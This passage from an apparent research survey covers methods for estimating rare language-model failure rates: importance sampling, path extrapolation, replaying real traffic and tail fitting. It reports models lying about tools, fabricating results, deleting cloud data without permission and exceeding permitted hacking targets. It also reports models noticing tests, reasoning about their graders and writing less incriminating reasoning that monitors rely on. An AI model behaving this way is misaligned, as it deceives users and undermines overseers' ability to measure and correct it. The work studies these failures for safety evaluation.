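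A different approach searches for failures without building a proposal model. The method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) starts with one answer, cuts it at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest. It accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours extreme scores, then repeats the process many times. The paper used this method to estimate how often a model trained on children's stories would write something very hard to read. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* tested the technique on five unlikely tokens. The technique gave good estimates for the two most common, with rates of about 6 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, but never found the three rarer ones among 128,000 answers per token.

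### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

Pernice and Aranguri avoid weights altogether. They start with a model and a less safe variant of it, and create a series of models between the two by mixing their logits, the raw scores that determine token probabilities. The mixed score for each token is

α × original + (1 − α) × variant,

so α = 1 gives the original model and α = 0 the variant. They measure the failure rate at several values of α where failures are common, plot its logarithm against α and extend a straight line to α = 1. They have no theoretical reason to expect a straight line, but found that the plots were roughly straight wherever the failure rate was well below 100%.

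They tried this on Qwen 3 4B and a version stripped of its tendency to refuse, using harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. Among requests that never got a harmful answer in 100 attempts, they tried to pick out those that would get at least one in 100,000 attempts. Their method matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers. But their measure of success depends only on how well a method ranks the requests. A method whose estimates were all ten times too low would get the same score, so the result doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate.

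Their method also did better than importance sampling, but that comparison used the fully altered variant as the proposal model, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues used. Their line-fitting procedure may be biased. It stops at the first value of α with no failures, so it tends to keep low rates whose estimates came out high by chance. This could make the line too shallow and the final estimate too high.

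*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* uses a similar path between the versions of a model before and after training that makes a failure rarer. ALE reverses the change that training made to the token probabilities, and continues past the earlier version until failures are common. In one example, Qwen3-8B had been trained to compare secret tokens in a way that doesn't leak information through timing, and it failed if it wrote an ordinary equality test instead. When ALE went past the earlier version by 4.5 times the size of the original training change, 124 of 1,024 answers failed.

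ALE needs only one such batch, because the failures in it also give the slope of the line. The failure rate P(α) is the sum of the probabilities p_α(y) of all failing answers, so its growth rate is the average of their growth rates:

d ln P(α)/dα = the average of d ln p_α(y)/dα over failing answers.

The evaluator can calculate each term on the right from the two versions' token probabilities. If the slope is s at the chosen point α\*, the estimate at any other point β is

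P(β) = P(α\*) · e^(s(β − α\*)).

Small errors in the slope matter because the extrapolation is long. Going from a 12% failure rate to one in 100,000 means dividing by about 12,000, and a 10% error in the slope would change the result by a factor of 2.6.

The choice of α\* also matters, because the line bends as the failure rate approaches 100%. ALE chooses α\* by measuring how far the altered model's token probabilities have moved from the earlier version's, which requires no labeled answers. When the researchers moved the measurement one step further out, only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts.

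At the points ALE selected, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly counted rate. The test cases were 29 short pieces of code and 12 complete functions, with failure rates down to a few in 100,000. Each estimate used about 1,000 labelled answers, whereas direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. The results include only cases with at least five failures in the direct count, so the accuracy for rarer failures is unknown. They also exclude a task for which ALE gave no estimate, under a rule that it gives none when more than half of the altered answers fail. Without that rule, its estimates for the task would have been 11 and 71 times too high, and the researchers added the rule only after seeing the direct counts.

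### Failures that the proposal model never shows

The most serious weakness of importance sampling is that a proposal model may make one kind of failure common and leave another rare. Suppose again that the original model fails once in 100,000 answers, but only a fifth of these failures are of the kind that the proposal model makes common. The proposal model produces this kind in 10% of its answers, while the other failures keep their original rate of 8 in a million. A sample of 500 answers has a 99.6% chance of including none of those other failures. The evaluator then reports a failure rate of 2 in a million, with an apparent error of 13%, when the true rate is 10 in a million.

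In the other 0.4% of samples, at least one of the neglected failures appears. Each such failure has a weight of 1, because the alteration didn't change its probability, so a single one adds 1/500 to the estimate and makes the estimate about 200 times too high. The estimator is still unbiased, since these rare overestimates balance the frequent underestimates. But an evaluator who runs the test once will almost certainly get an underestimate with a narrow error range.

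Something similar happened on one encryption task in the ALE experiments. The trained model failed 21 times in about 175,000 direct runs, but none of those failing programs appeared among the altered model's failures. Importance sampling gave an estimate 77 times too low, and even the upper end of its 95% interval was 50 times too low.

Another task asked for a function that converts data files from one format to another. Training had taught the model to use a safe file loader, and ALE's alteration reverses that training. But for the later versions, every failing program in the direct count used the safe loader and missed an error that a malicious file can cause. For one of these versions, the importance sampling estimate was 24 times too low and ALE's extrapolation was 8 times too low. For another, a single unusual failure pushed the importance sampling estimate to 11 times the true rate.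 ALE's estimate for that version was close to the direct count, but none of the failing programs in the count had appeared among the altered failures, so the agreement was probably partly luck.

Making the alteration stronger doesn't solve the problem. In another ALE experiment, importance sampling estimates were accurate to within a factor of three in all 35 test cases at the chosen strength. When the alteration was three steps stronger, the median error was still only a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. The sample no longer included the answer that had supplied 99% of the estimate for that case at a milder setting.

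When the altered model did produce nearly all the failing programs in the direct count, importance sampling was more accurate than ALE's extrapolation. An evaluator can't tell in advance which situation applies, because finding out requires the direct count that the method is meant to replace. The spread of the observed weights can't reveal a kind of failure that is missing from the sample, and neither can a confidence interval calculated from the same answers. (A fitted tail can miss hidden failures too.)

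Using several proposal models built in different ways would make it less likely that they all miss the same kind of failure. Comparing ALE's two estimates from one batch takes less compute, and a large gap between them is a warning sign. But only direct runs of the original model can bound the rate of failures that every proposal model misses. In the example above, ruling out a missed kind of failure with a rate of 8 in a million would take about 375,000 failure-free runs, by the rule of three.

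### Scoring the estimates

Researchers who compare these methods need a measure of error that penalizes underestimates adequately. Under the usual measure, squared relative error, an estimate of zero has an error of only 1, while an estimate ten times too high has an error of 81. A method that usually misses most of the failures can therefore look accurate unless researchers repeat the test often enough to see its rare, enormous overestimates. In one comparison, iterative unalignment seemed to improve most on direct sampling for the event whose rate it estimated least accurately.

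The researchers therefore measure error in powers of ten and report the bound that 95% of repeated estimates fall within. On this scale, an estimate ten times too low has the same size of error as one ten times too high, and an estimate of zero has infinite error.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a score with an adjustable balance. If the true rate is μ and the estimate is m, the penalty is

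∫ (t − μ)(t + ε)^(−k) dt,

where the integral runs from μ to m. The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. When ε is negligible, k = 1.5 penalises equal factors of overestimation and underestimation equally, and a higher k makes underestimates cost more. With k = 2, for example, an estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4. The score is also "proper", which means that a forecaster can't expect to improve it by reporting anything other than an honest best estimate.

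Which method scores best can depend on how heavily the score penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. Multilevel splitting usually did better when both were penalized equally, but Wu and Hilton's activation method could do better when underestimates were penalized much more, because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model would probably prefer a score that penalizes underestimates much more. With either score, researchers can test a method only on failures whose true rates they know, which excludes the very rare safety failures that matter most.

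### Weights over long outputs

An answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the two models multiply. Suppose each ratio typically differs from 1 by about 10%, independently of the others. The logarithm of the weight is then a sum of many small random terms, and its variance grows in proportion to the answer's length. If this sum is roughly normal, the required sample size grows exponentially with length, as the table shows.

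| Length of output | Increase in the required sample, compared with equal weights |
|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 1.6 times |
| 200 tokens | 7 times |
| 500 tokens | 150 times |
| 1,000 tokens | 22,000 times |
| 10,000 tokens | more than 10⁴³ times |

Only the tokens the model writes contribute to the weight, so a long prompt doesn't cause this problem. But an agent may write many thousands of tokens in a single run.

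Angell and colleagues address the problem mainly by switching back to the original model. After the switch, both models give the same probabilities, so every later ratio is 1. This makes sense when the opening words decide the outcome, as they often do when a model either refuses or complies. It would be harder to apply to an agent that could make a dangerous choice at any point in a long run. Blending the two models gives weaker protection. If the blend weights them equally, no ratio can exceed 2, but the product over 50 tokens could be as large as 2⁵⁰.

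Iterative unalignment uses a training penalty to control the difference at every token. In tests, the required sample size stayed small as answers grew from 10 to 50 tokens, although 50 tokens is very short. In the method of Dorman and colleagues, the weight depends only on the answer's score, so longer answers don't make it unstable, but the search still has to find the failures.

Extrapolating along a path doesn't use weights, so this problem doesn't affect the final estimate in the same way. It relies on the line staying straight past the last point with observed failures, which nobody can check. ALE also calculates its slope by summing one term per token, and the average of these sums may become noisier as answers get longer.

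### Access, judges and agents

Most of these methods require much more access than an ordinary user of a commercial model has. The table shows what each one needs and the lowest failure rates at which researchers have checked it against a reference.

| Method | Models tested | Lowest rates checked | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Five open models | About 1 in 10,000 | Model weights |
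| Iterative unalignment | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 | About 1 in a billion | Model weights |
| Path extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | Qwen 3 4B | 1 in 100,000, for ranking only | Logits of the model and a less safe variant |
| ALE | Qwen3-8B | A few in 100,000 | Full token probabilities of two versions |

Developers have all of this for their own models, and usually have earlier or less safe versions that could serve as the variant. Outside evaluators can use the methods on open models but would need the developer's cooperation for closed ones. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposal models might need only the token probabilities and the ability to write the start of an answer.

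All the methods also need an accurate judge to decide which answers are failures. Importance sampling corrects for the altered model but not for the judge's mistakes. If the true failure rate is one in 100,000 and the judge wrongly flags one ordinary answer in 10,000, the estimate will settle at about 11 times the true rate, however many answers the evaluator draws. The same error rate would hardly affect the estimate in a test with a 5% failure rate.

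None of these studies tested long runs by agents that use tools. Angell and colleagues used single questions and models without a separate reasoning stage, and ALE's longest tasks were short functions. Angell and colleagues also give a formula for conversations with several turns. Its weight is the product of the ratios for the model's own words only, because the user's replies depend on the conversation so far and not on which model produced it. The same reasoning would apply to the results of an agent's tool calls, so importance sampling works for agents in principle. However, the table of output lengths suggests that it would be impractical unless the alteration affected only a few decisions in each run.

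Pernice and Aranguri propose applying path extrapolation to any test with a pass-or-fail result, including one with many turns. This looks more practical for agents because the evaluator only has to count failed runs at each point on the path. But a strongly altered agent may get worse at its task and never reach the stage where the dangerous failure can occur. Its failure rate could then fall as the alteration gets stronger, and a straight line would be the wrong model. The altered agent would also have to run in a sealed environment, since the alteration is meant to make it do harm.

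An evaluator must also choose the prompts and define the failure before using any of these methods. A developer who doesn't know what users will ask, or which kinds of misbehaviour to look for, would have to learn that from real use.

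## The view that deployment should be rehearsed on real traffic

A developer whose models are already in use can test a new model on real conversations. Before a release, OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts how often the reply is unacceptable. On this view, the best forecast comes from a test that resembles deployment as closely as possible, and the developer should check the forecast after release. The method doesn't require altering the model or assuming the shape of a tail, but it can only measure failures common enough to appear in the replayed sample.

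### How the simulation works

Williams and colleagues pick user messages at random from recent conversations, delete everything after each one, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described yet, and the researchers add anything important to their list of misbehaviours. They write grading instructions for each item, freeze them, and have a grader model flag the replies that match. The share of flagged replies is the forecast. After release, they apply the same graders to the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

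The simulation covers only one reply, so it can't show how users would have responded to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software, so the forecasts may not hold for those uses.

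The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and most of the other nine were kinds of deception, such as inventing the results of a search. GPT-5 graded every reply. Its mistakes affect both the forecast and the later measurement, so a close match between the two doesn't show that the grades were right. As with importance sampling, false flags distort the rarest categories most.

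### The GPT-5.4 forecasts

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The final forecasts were therefore blind but not produced entirely before deployment. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

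One test was whether the simulation could predict which failures would become more common and which would become rarer. It was compared with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). The simulation was right in every case where the Challenging Prompts were right.

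The gap is real but smaller than it looks from the percentages. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where neither the old model nor the new one failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change. Only four of the 13 cases concerned GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right, and the Challenging Prompts got two. With the smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

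Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But the categories differ in frequency by a factor of more than 100, so any method that can tell the common ones from the rare ones will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

The table compares the two forecasts for six of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

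| Category | GPT-5.2's observed rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would beat the assumption that nothing changes. It did so in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The score measures how surprising the observed counts would be if the forecast were true. The same proportional error worsens the score about 100 times more in a category with 300 cases per 100,000 than in one with 3. Three categories therefore largely decided the result. The simulation gained a lot on lying about tools but lost more on fabricated facts and calculator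 hacking. Because the score gives so little weight to rare categories, it is also a poor guide to how well the method would forecast rare failures.

Where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had a smaller error than the old rate in 8 of 11 categories. Where rates had changed less, it had a smaller error in only 3 of 9. But this split favours the simulation in the first group, because the old rate is bound to be wrong wherever the rate has changed a lot, and a developer can't know in advance which categories those will be. In practice, the simulation is useful because it can give developers a sign of a coming change, whereas a developer who had reused GPT-5.2's rates would have had no sign that lying about tools was about to triple.

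The simulation outperformed rates calculated from the Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers corrected an error in those baseline rates after seeing the results, so they don't treat the finding as confirmed.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in calculator hacking, the misuse of the browser tool described earlier. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The forecast implied a fall of 85% from GPT-5.2's rate of 11, but the behaviour became three times as common.

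Chance doesn't explain the underestimate. A rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases in 200,000 replies. With a count of three, the true rate in the simulation could plausibly be as high as 4.4 per 100,000, which is still eight times too low.

A forecast can go wrong because users start asking different things or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own deployment. The users' requests then match, so any remaining difference from the observed rate must come from the environment or from chance. They measured the effect of changed requests by comparing this simulation with the original one, which used GPT-5.2's conversations. The two errors multiply and can partly cancel if one is too high and the other too low.

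The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21. Changed requests can explain a factor of at most 2.5 of that, which leaves a factor of at least eight for the environment. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves real users. They have since fixed that difference.

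This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. A developer can run part of the check before release by replaying the current model on its own traffic and comparing the result with its known failure rates. But a small discrepancy for the old model doesn't guarantee a small one for the new model, which may use its tools differently. The breakdown also comes from successive models in one series, and the researchers warn against assuming it would hold after a large change in what a model can do.

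The audit for unknown misbehaviour has had only one real success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit found this behaviour when the researchers later ran it on a simulation of that release. They call this limited evidence, because the behaviour was fairly common. An experiment in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) suggests that unfamiliar failures can also look less serious than they are. The researchers took cases that their monitor for coding agents had rated as severe and removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the cases as at least moderate, but fewer than half as severe.

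### Whether the model can tell

Models often recognise when they are being tested, and if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, forecasts based on that test will underestimate its failure rate. Williams and colleagues showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also used monitors to search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee it.

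| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Replayed conversations avoid these because real people wrote them. However, the researchers didn't ask the detector to distinguish replayed conversations from real ones, so the similar percentages don't rule out that a model could tell them apart. In an online discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues, someone replied that tool errors and unexpected file changes trigger suspicion in both real and simulated traffic. The chat simulation didn't imitate tools in detail, which may be why the simulated rates were slightly lower.

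### Simulated tools for agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and their results depend on files and services that have changed since the original run. Giving an untested model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 runs from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then compared a real and a simulated final turn and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of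 them. Random guessing would give 50%.

A simulation could produce convincing transcripts and still get the rate of a rare failure wrong, so comparing misbehaviour rates is a more useful check. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own Codex traffic, the simulated rates were just about within the error bars of the real ones. The original run is a less useful guide when a new model takes a very different approach to the task, which is when new failures seem most likely. The simulation also replaces only the last turn, so it misses failures the new model would have made earlier in the run.

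Later results are less reassuring about realism. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a newer judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic. That traffic came from several models, so OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% the better measure. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, showed awareness in 2.8% of runs on the same tasks, so newer models may be getting better at spotting the simulation.

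### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's private traffic. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a substitute by replaying 100,000 of its conversations with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat results also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, where guessing would give 50%.

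That is a good result given that the conversations date from 2023 and 2024. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at close to its real rate, although the original conversations were with much older models.

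For six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, Sheahan and Carroll report forecast errors about 37 times larger than for the rest. The 37-fold difference is hard to reconcile with the average factor of 3.6 they give for all the misalignment categories, so it may be due to a few very large errors. Still, WildChat is poorly suited to studying agents, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages.

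Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The effect was much larger for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know what the model believed.

### Use in later system cards

OpenAI has used the method in several releases since GPT-5.4. In April 2026, it still called the method experimental and warned that the estimates sometimes had significant biases. By July, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), when GPT-5.5 was replayed on its own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment.

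The GPT-5.6 card compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that any bias common to both cancels out. The comparison predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that most other categories would not change significantly. It also predicted more severe misbehaviour in coding work inside OpenAI, such as deleting cloud data without permission. Monitoring of internal use then found increases of similar size. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation. Much of the method's appeal is that its forecasts can be checked, so a developer who improves the simulation should also keep the old version running until the deployment results are available.

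To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a difference too large to be chance. The difference may still overstate the improvement, because the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating things there. Astra was also more aware of being evaluated, which could have lowered its count, although the gap was about as large on tasks where neither model mentioned being tested.

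Fewer flags on ordinary coding tasks are also weak evidence about behaviour on unusual ones. The card describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Astra worked on very difficult simulated hacking problems. In one version, where the instructions didn't mention internet access, it went beyond its permitted targets in 60 of 499 runs. If one task in a million were like this, such behaviour would occur about once in 8 million tasks, and a replay of 54,218 would almost certainly miss it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar gap in practice, in which a model built for very long tasks failed during internal use in ways that existing tests had missed.

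### The floor on detectable rates

OpenAI says that, in its experiments, the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A single case in a sample of 200,000 is compatible with any rate from about one in 8 million to one in 36,000. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, a failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages would happen 12,500 times a day.

Halving the lowest failure rate that a replay can detect requires replaying twice as many conversations. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Using real traffic makes the sample representative, but the estimate still has the same limits as any other count of rare events.

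Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the selection. OpenAI's sampling method, LASER, uses classifiers and reasoning models to find conversations worth evaluating. But neither approach helps with failures that arise only when people use a new model in ways that the old conversations don't contain.

A developer could also combine replayed traffic with Jones and colleagues' tail forecasts by sampling many replies, instead of one, to each of the riskiest conversations. The developer could then estimate failure rates too low for replay alone to measure, if the usual assumptions about the tail hold.

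## Whether visible near misses foretell unseen failures

Near misses on a road help predict crashes because both arise when two vehicles head for the same place at the same time. Extrapolating from a fitted tail also relies on near misses and failures sharing a cause, so it can badly underestimate the risk if some failures have a different one.

### Failure modes that the test misses

Suppose that one query in 10,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes a model misbehave, and that nothing about the model's other answers hints at this. Failures that share a cause in this way form a failure mode. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including no query with the phrase, while a deployment of 100,000 queries is almost certain to include one. In general, if a mode affects a share ε of queries, the chance that it is absent from m test queries but present among n deployment queries is

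(1 − ε)ᵐ [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ].

For a test of 1,000 queries and a deployment of 100,000, this chance is above 50% for any failure mode that affects between about one query in 140,000 and one in 1,400. Doubling the test to 2,000 queries hardly helps, since it lowers the chance of missing the phrase only from 90% to 82%.

In the earlier Gumbel-tail example, extrapolating a line through the highest scores of 1,000 queries gave a 19% elicitation probability for the riskiest of 100,000 deployment queries. If the phrase works 99% of the time, the true probability is 99%. The visible tail would produce about five failures in that deployment, and the phrase would add about ten more.

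### Four sources of forecast error

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error of the Gumbel-tail forecast into four parts:

forecast − highest deployment score = T + C − G + remainder.

Each part is measured in units of the tail's slope, which is how much the score rises when queries become e (about 2.7) times rarer.

The rank term, T, is needed because the exact rarity of the highest test scores is unknown. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event. On a logarithmic scale, its average rarity is closer to one in 1,780, while the tenth highest score is close to its assumed position. This makes the fitted line too steep on average, so the forecast tends to be too high. With ten scores, the average excess is 0.8 units when the deployment is ten times as large as the test, 1.5 units at 100 times and 2.3 units at 1,000 times. These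 figures are the same for every model with a straight tail, and a simulation of a million tests matched them closely.

An evaluator can remove the average excess by assuming slightly different ranks, but the random error remains. With 44 test queries and 891 deployment queries, the typical error on a perfectly straight tail is about 3.2 units. No forecast that shifts and scales with the ten highest scores can bring it below about 2.3.

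The curvature term, C, depends on how the tail bends. The forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, as they do when the shape parameter ξ is negative, and too low if they become rare more slowly.

The occupancy term, G, is the effect of a missed mode, a kind of query that appears in the deployment but not in the test. If the highest score in the missed mode exceeds the highest score among all the other queries, G is the difference. Otherwise, G is zero. The remainder is what these approximations leave out. In large tests it is negligible for exponential and log-normal tails, but for very heavy or bounded tails it stays about as large as the rank term.

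A missed mode can easily outweigh the upward bias, because the test does not limit G. The bias grows by only about 0.7 units for each tenfold increase in exposure, and a unit is small when the visible tail is flat. In the example with the phrase, one unit is 0.22 points on the score scale, so the average upward bias is about 0.33 points. A query with a 99% elicitation probability scores 4.6, while the line predicts −0.5. The missed mode makes the forecast about 5 points too low, which is 15 times the average upward bias.

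Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution could reduce the curvature error but not G, because the test scores contain no information about the hidden mode. Further safety training can even increase G if it lowers the scores of ordinary queries but leaves the hidden mode unchanged.

### Training a model to have a predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that it may be easier to change the model than the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of queries at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. They allow only adjustments that would lower a query's risk score, because otherwise training can make the forecast more accurate by making the model worse. In an early trial without this restriction, the average forecast error fell sharply,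 but the chance of failure on the riskiest query rose from about 11% to over 50%.

Their main language experiment is a game in which a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, has to keep a one-word password secret. The risk score depends on the probability that the model's next word is the password. Most prompts are moderately hard attempts to extract the password, but 0.32% end in a string that a search algorithm optimised to make the model leak it. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, while the 891 deployment prompts almost always contain at least one. They trained on 33 passwords and tested the forecasts on seven others.

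The new training method cut the typical error in forecasts of the highest leak probability from a factor of nearly 60 to a factor of less than 2. It reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60, while training the model only to leak less, correcting the forecasts afterwards, or doing both reduced it by a factor of less than 6.

The other main experiment used an agent that crosses a small grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of layouts contained many traps and the rest had none, so a test of 96 layouts usually missed the dangerous kind and a deployment of 1,920 usually included it. The risk score was the expected shortfall from the best possible result. The new training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for better performance did as well, with a factor of 15. When the researchers also corrected the forecasts afterwards, the factors were 52 for the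 new training and 26 for ordinary training.

These results are good evidence that training can make a known failure mode predictable, but much weaker evidence about unknown modes, because the training data included the optimised prompts and the trap-filled layouts. A developer who already has examples of a failure mode could also add them to the test. The method would then be most useful for making many later forecasts from small tests, which is the use Schwarzer and Niekum suggest.

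Training against a score can also make it a poor measure of safety. In the first runs on real toxic prompts, the score was the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts improved in all 12 runs, but every model began its replies with the same two asterisks, and in the cases the researchers checked, none gave a usable answer to any of 16 ordinary prompts. Later runs limited more tightly how far the model could change. In those runs, the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally, and the squared error fell by a factor of 3.2. The password result held up better under a similar check. The researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger model and found 388 leaks before training, 170 of which came after the first word, and none after training.

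### Tails that change with the score and the sample

An evaluator could correct for the usual error of these forecasts if that error is stable. Schwarzer and Niekum tested its stability by computing several scores for WildChat conversations and forecasting the highest score in deployments ten times as large as the test. The table gives the average error in units of the tail's slope, with positive numbers for forecasts that were too high. A perfectly straight tail would give about 0.8 in every entry.

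| Score | 1,000 test prompts | 5,000 test prompts | 25,000 test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | 0.58 | 1.85 | 0.99 |
| Toxicity rating | 1.09 | 2.46 | 0.95 |
| Chance that a reply begins with an offensive word | −2.53 | 0.35 | 3.38 |
| Improbability of the reply, average per token | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Improbability of the reply, total | 1.32 | −0.66 | −2.14 |

Only the average improbability per token approached the straight-tail value steadily as the test grew. The forecasts for offensive words went from too low to too high, while those for total improbability went from too high to too low. The researchers suspect that some scores have a maximum that the fitted line exceeds, but the results varied too much between test sizes to confirm this. An evaluator who measured the error on only one score, or at only one test size, could therefore correct the next forecast in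 the wrong direction.

The earlier forecasts for toxic prompts were too low for all eleven models, but by very different amounts. In tests of 44 prompts, at the deployment size where each model's forecasts did worst, the highest probability was typically 5 times the forecast for Gemma 3 1B and 246 times for Gemma 3 27B, with the other models in between. The error showed no consistent trend with model size. The cause is unclear, because a forecast can be too low both when the tail bends upwards and when the test misses a kind of prompt.

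### A score that rises as failure approaches

The choice of score matters as much as the fitting method, and the score has to rise before every important kind of failure. A toxicity rating may help estimate the risk of an extremely toxic answer, but there is little reason to expect it to help estimate the risk of sabotage.

The requirement is easiest to meet when the score directly measures the harm. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) studied answers that waste computing resources, and scored them by length or repetition. An answer of 5,000 tokens is a milder version of one with 10,000. Their method applies multilevel splitting to random prompts, and it needed as few as 200 answers to estimate the probability of a severe case. But they generated the prompts as strings of tokens from another model's vocabulary, and they caution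 that the probabilities are not estimates for real use. The search also works best when small changes to a prompt lead gradually from mild cases to severe ones, so it would have no milder cases to guide it toward a secret phrase that works only when complete.

An earlier attempt to apply extreme value theory to neural networks shows how a score can fail without warning. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tried to estimate the smallest alteration to an image that would change a classifier's answer. Let g be the gap between the classifier's scores for its current answer and a rival answer. If g cannot change by more than L per unit of alteration, then no alteration smaller than g/L can change the answer. For example, if g is 2 and L is 10, no alteration smaller than 0.2 can change the answer.

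L is the steepest slope anywhere near the image, so the researchers measured slopes at random nearby points, fitted a distribution from the bounded extreme value family to the highest ones, and used its upper limit as their estimate of L. They called the estimate of g/L the CLEVER score. The score agreed fairly well with the size of the alterations that strong attacks needed.

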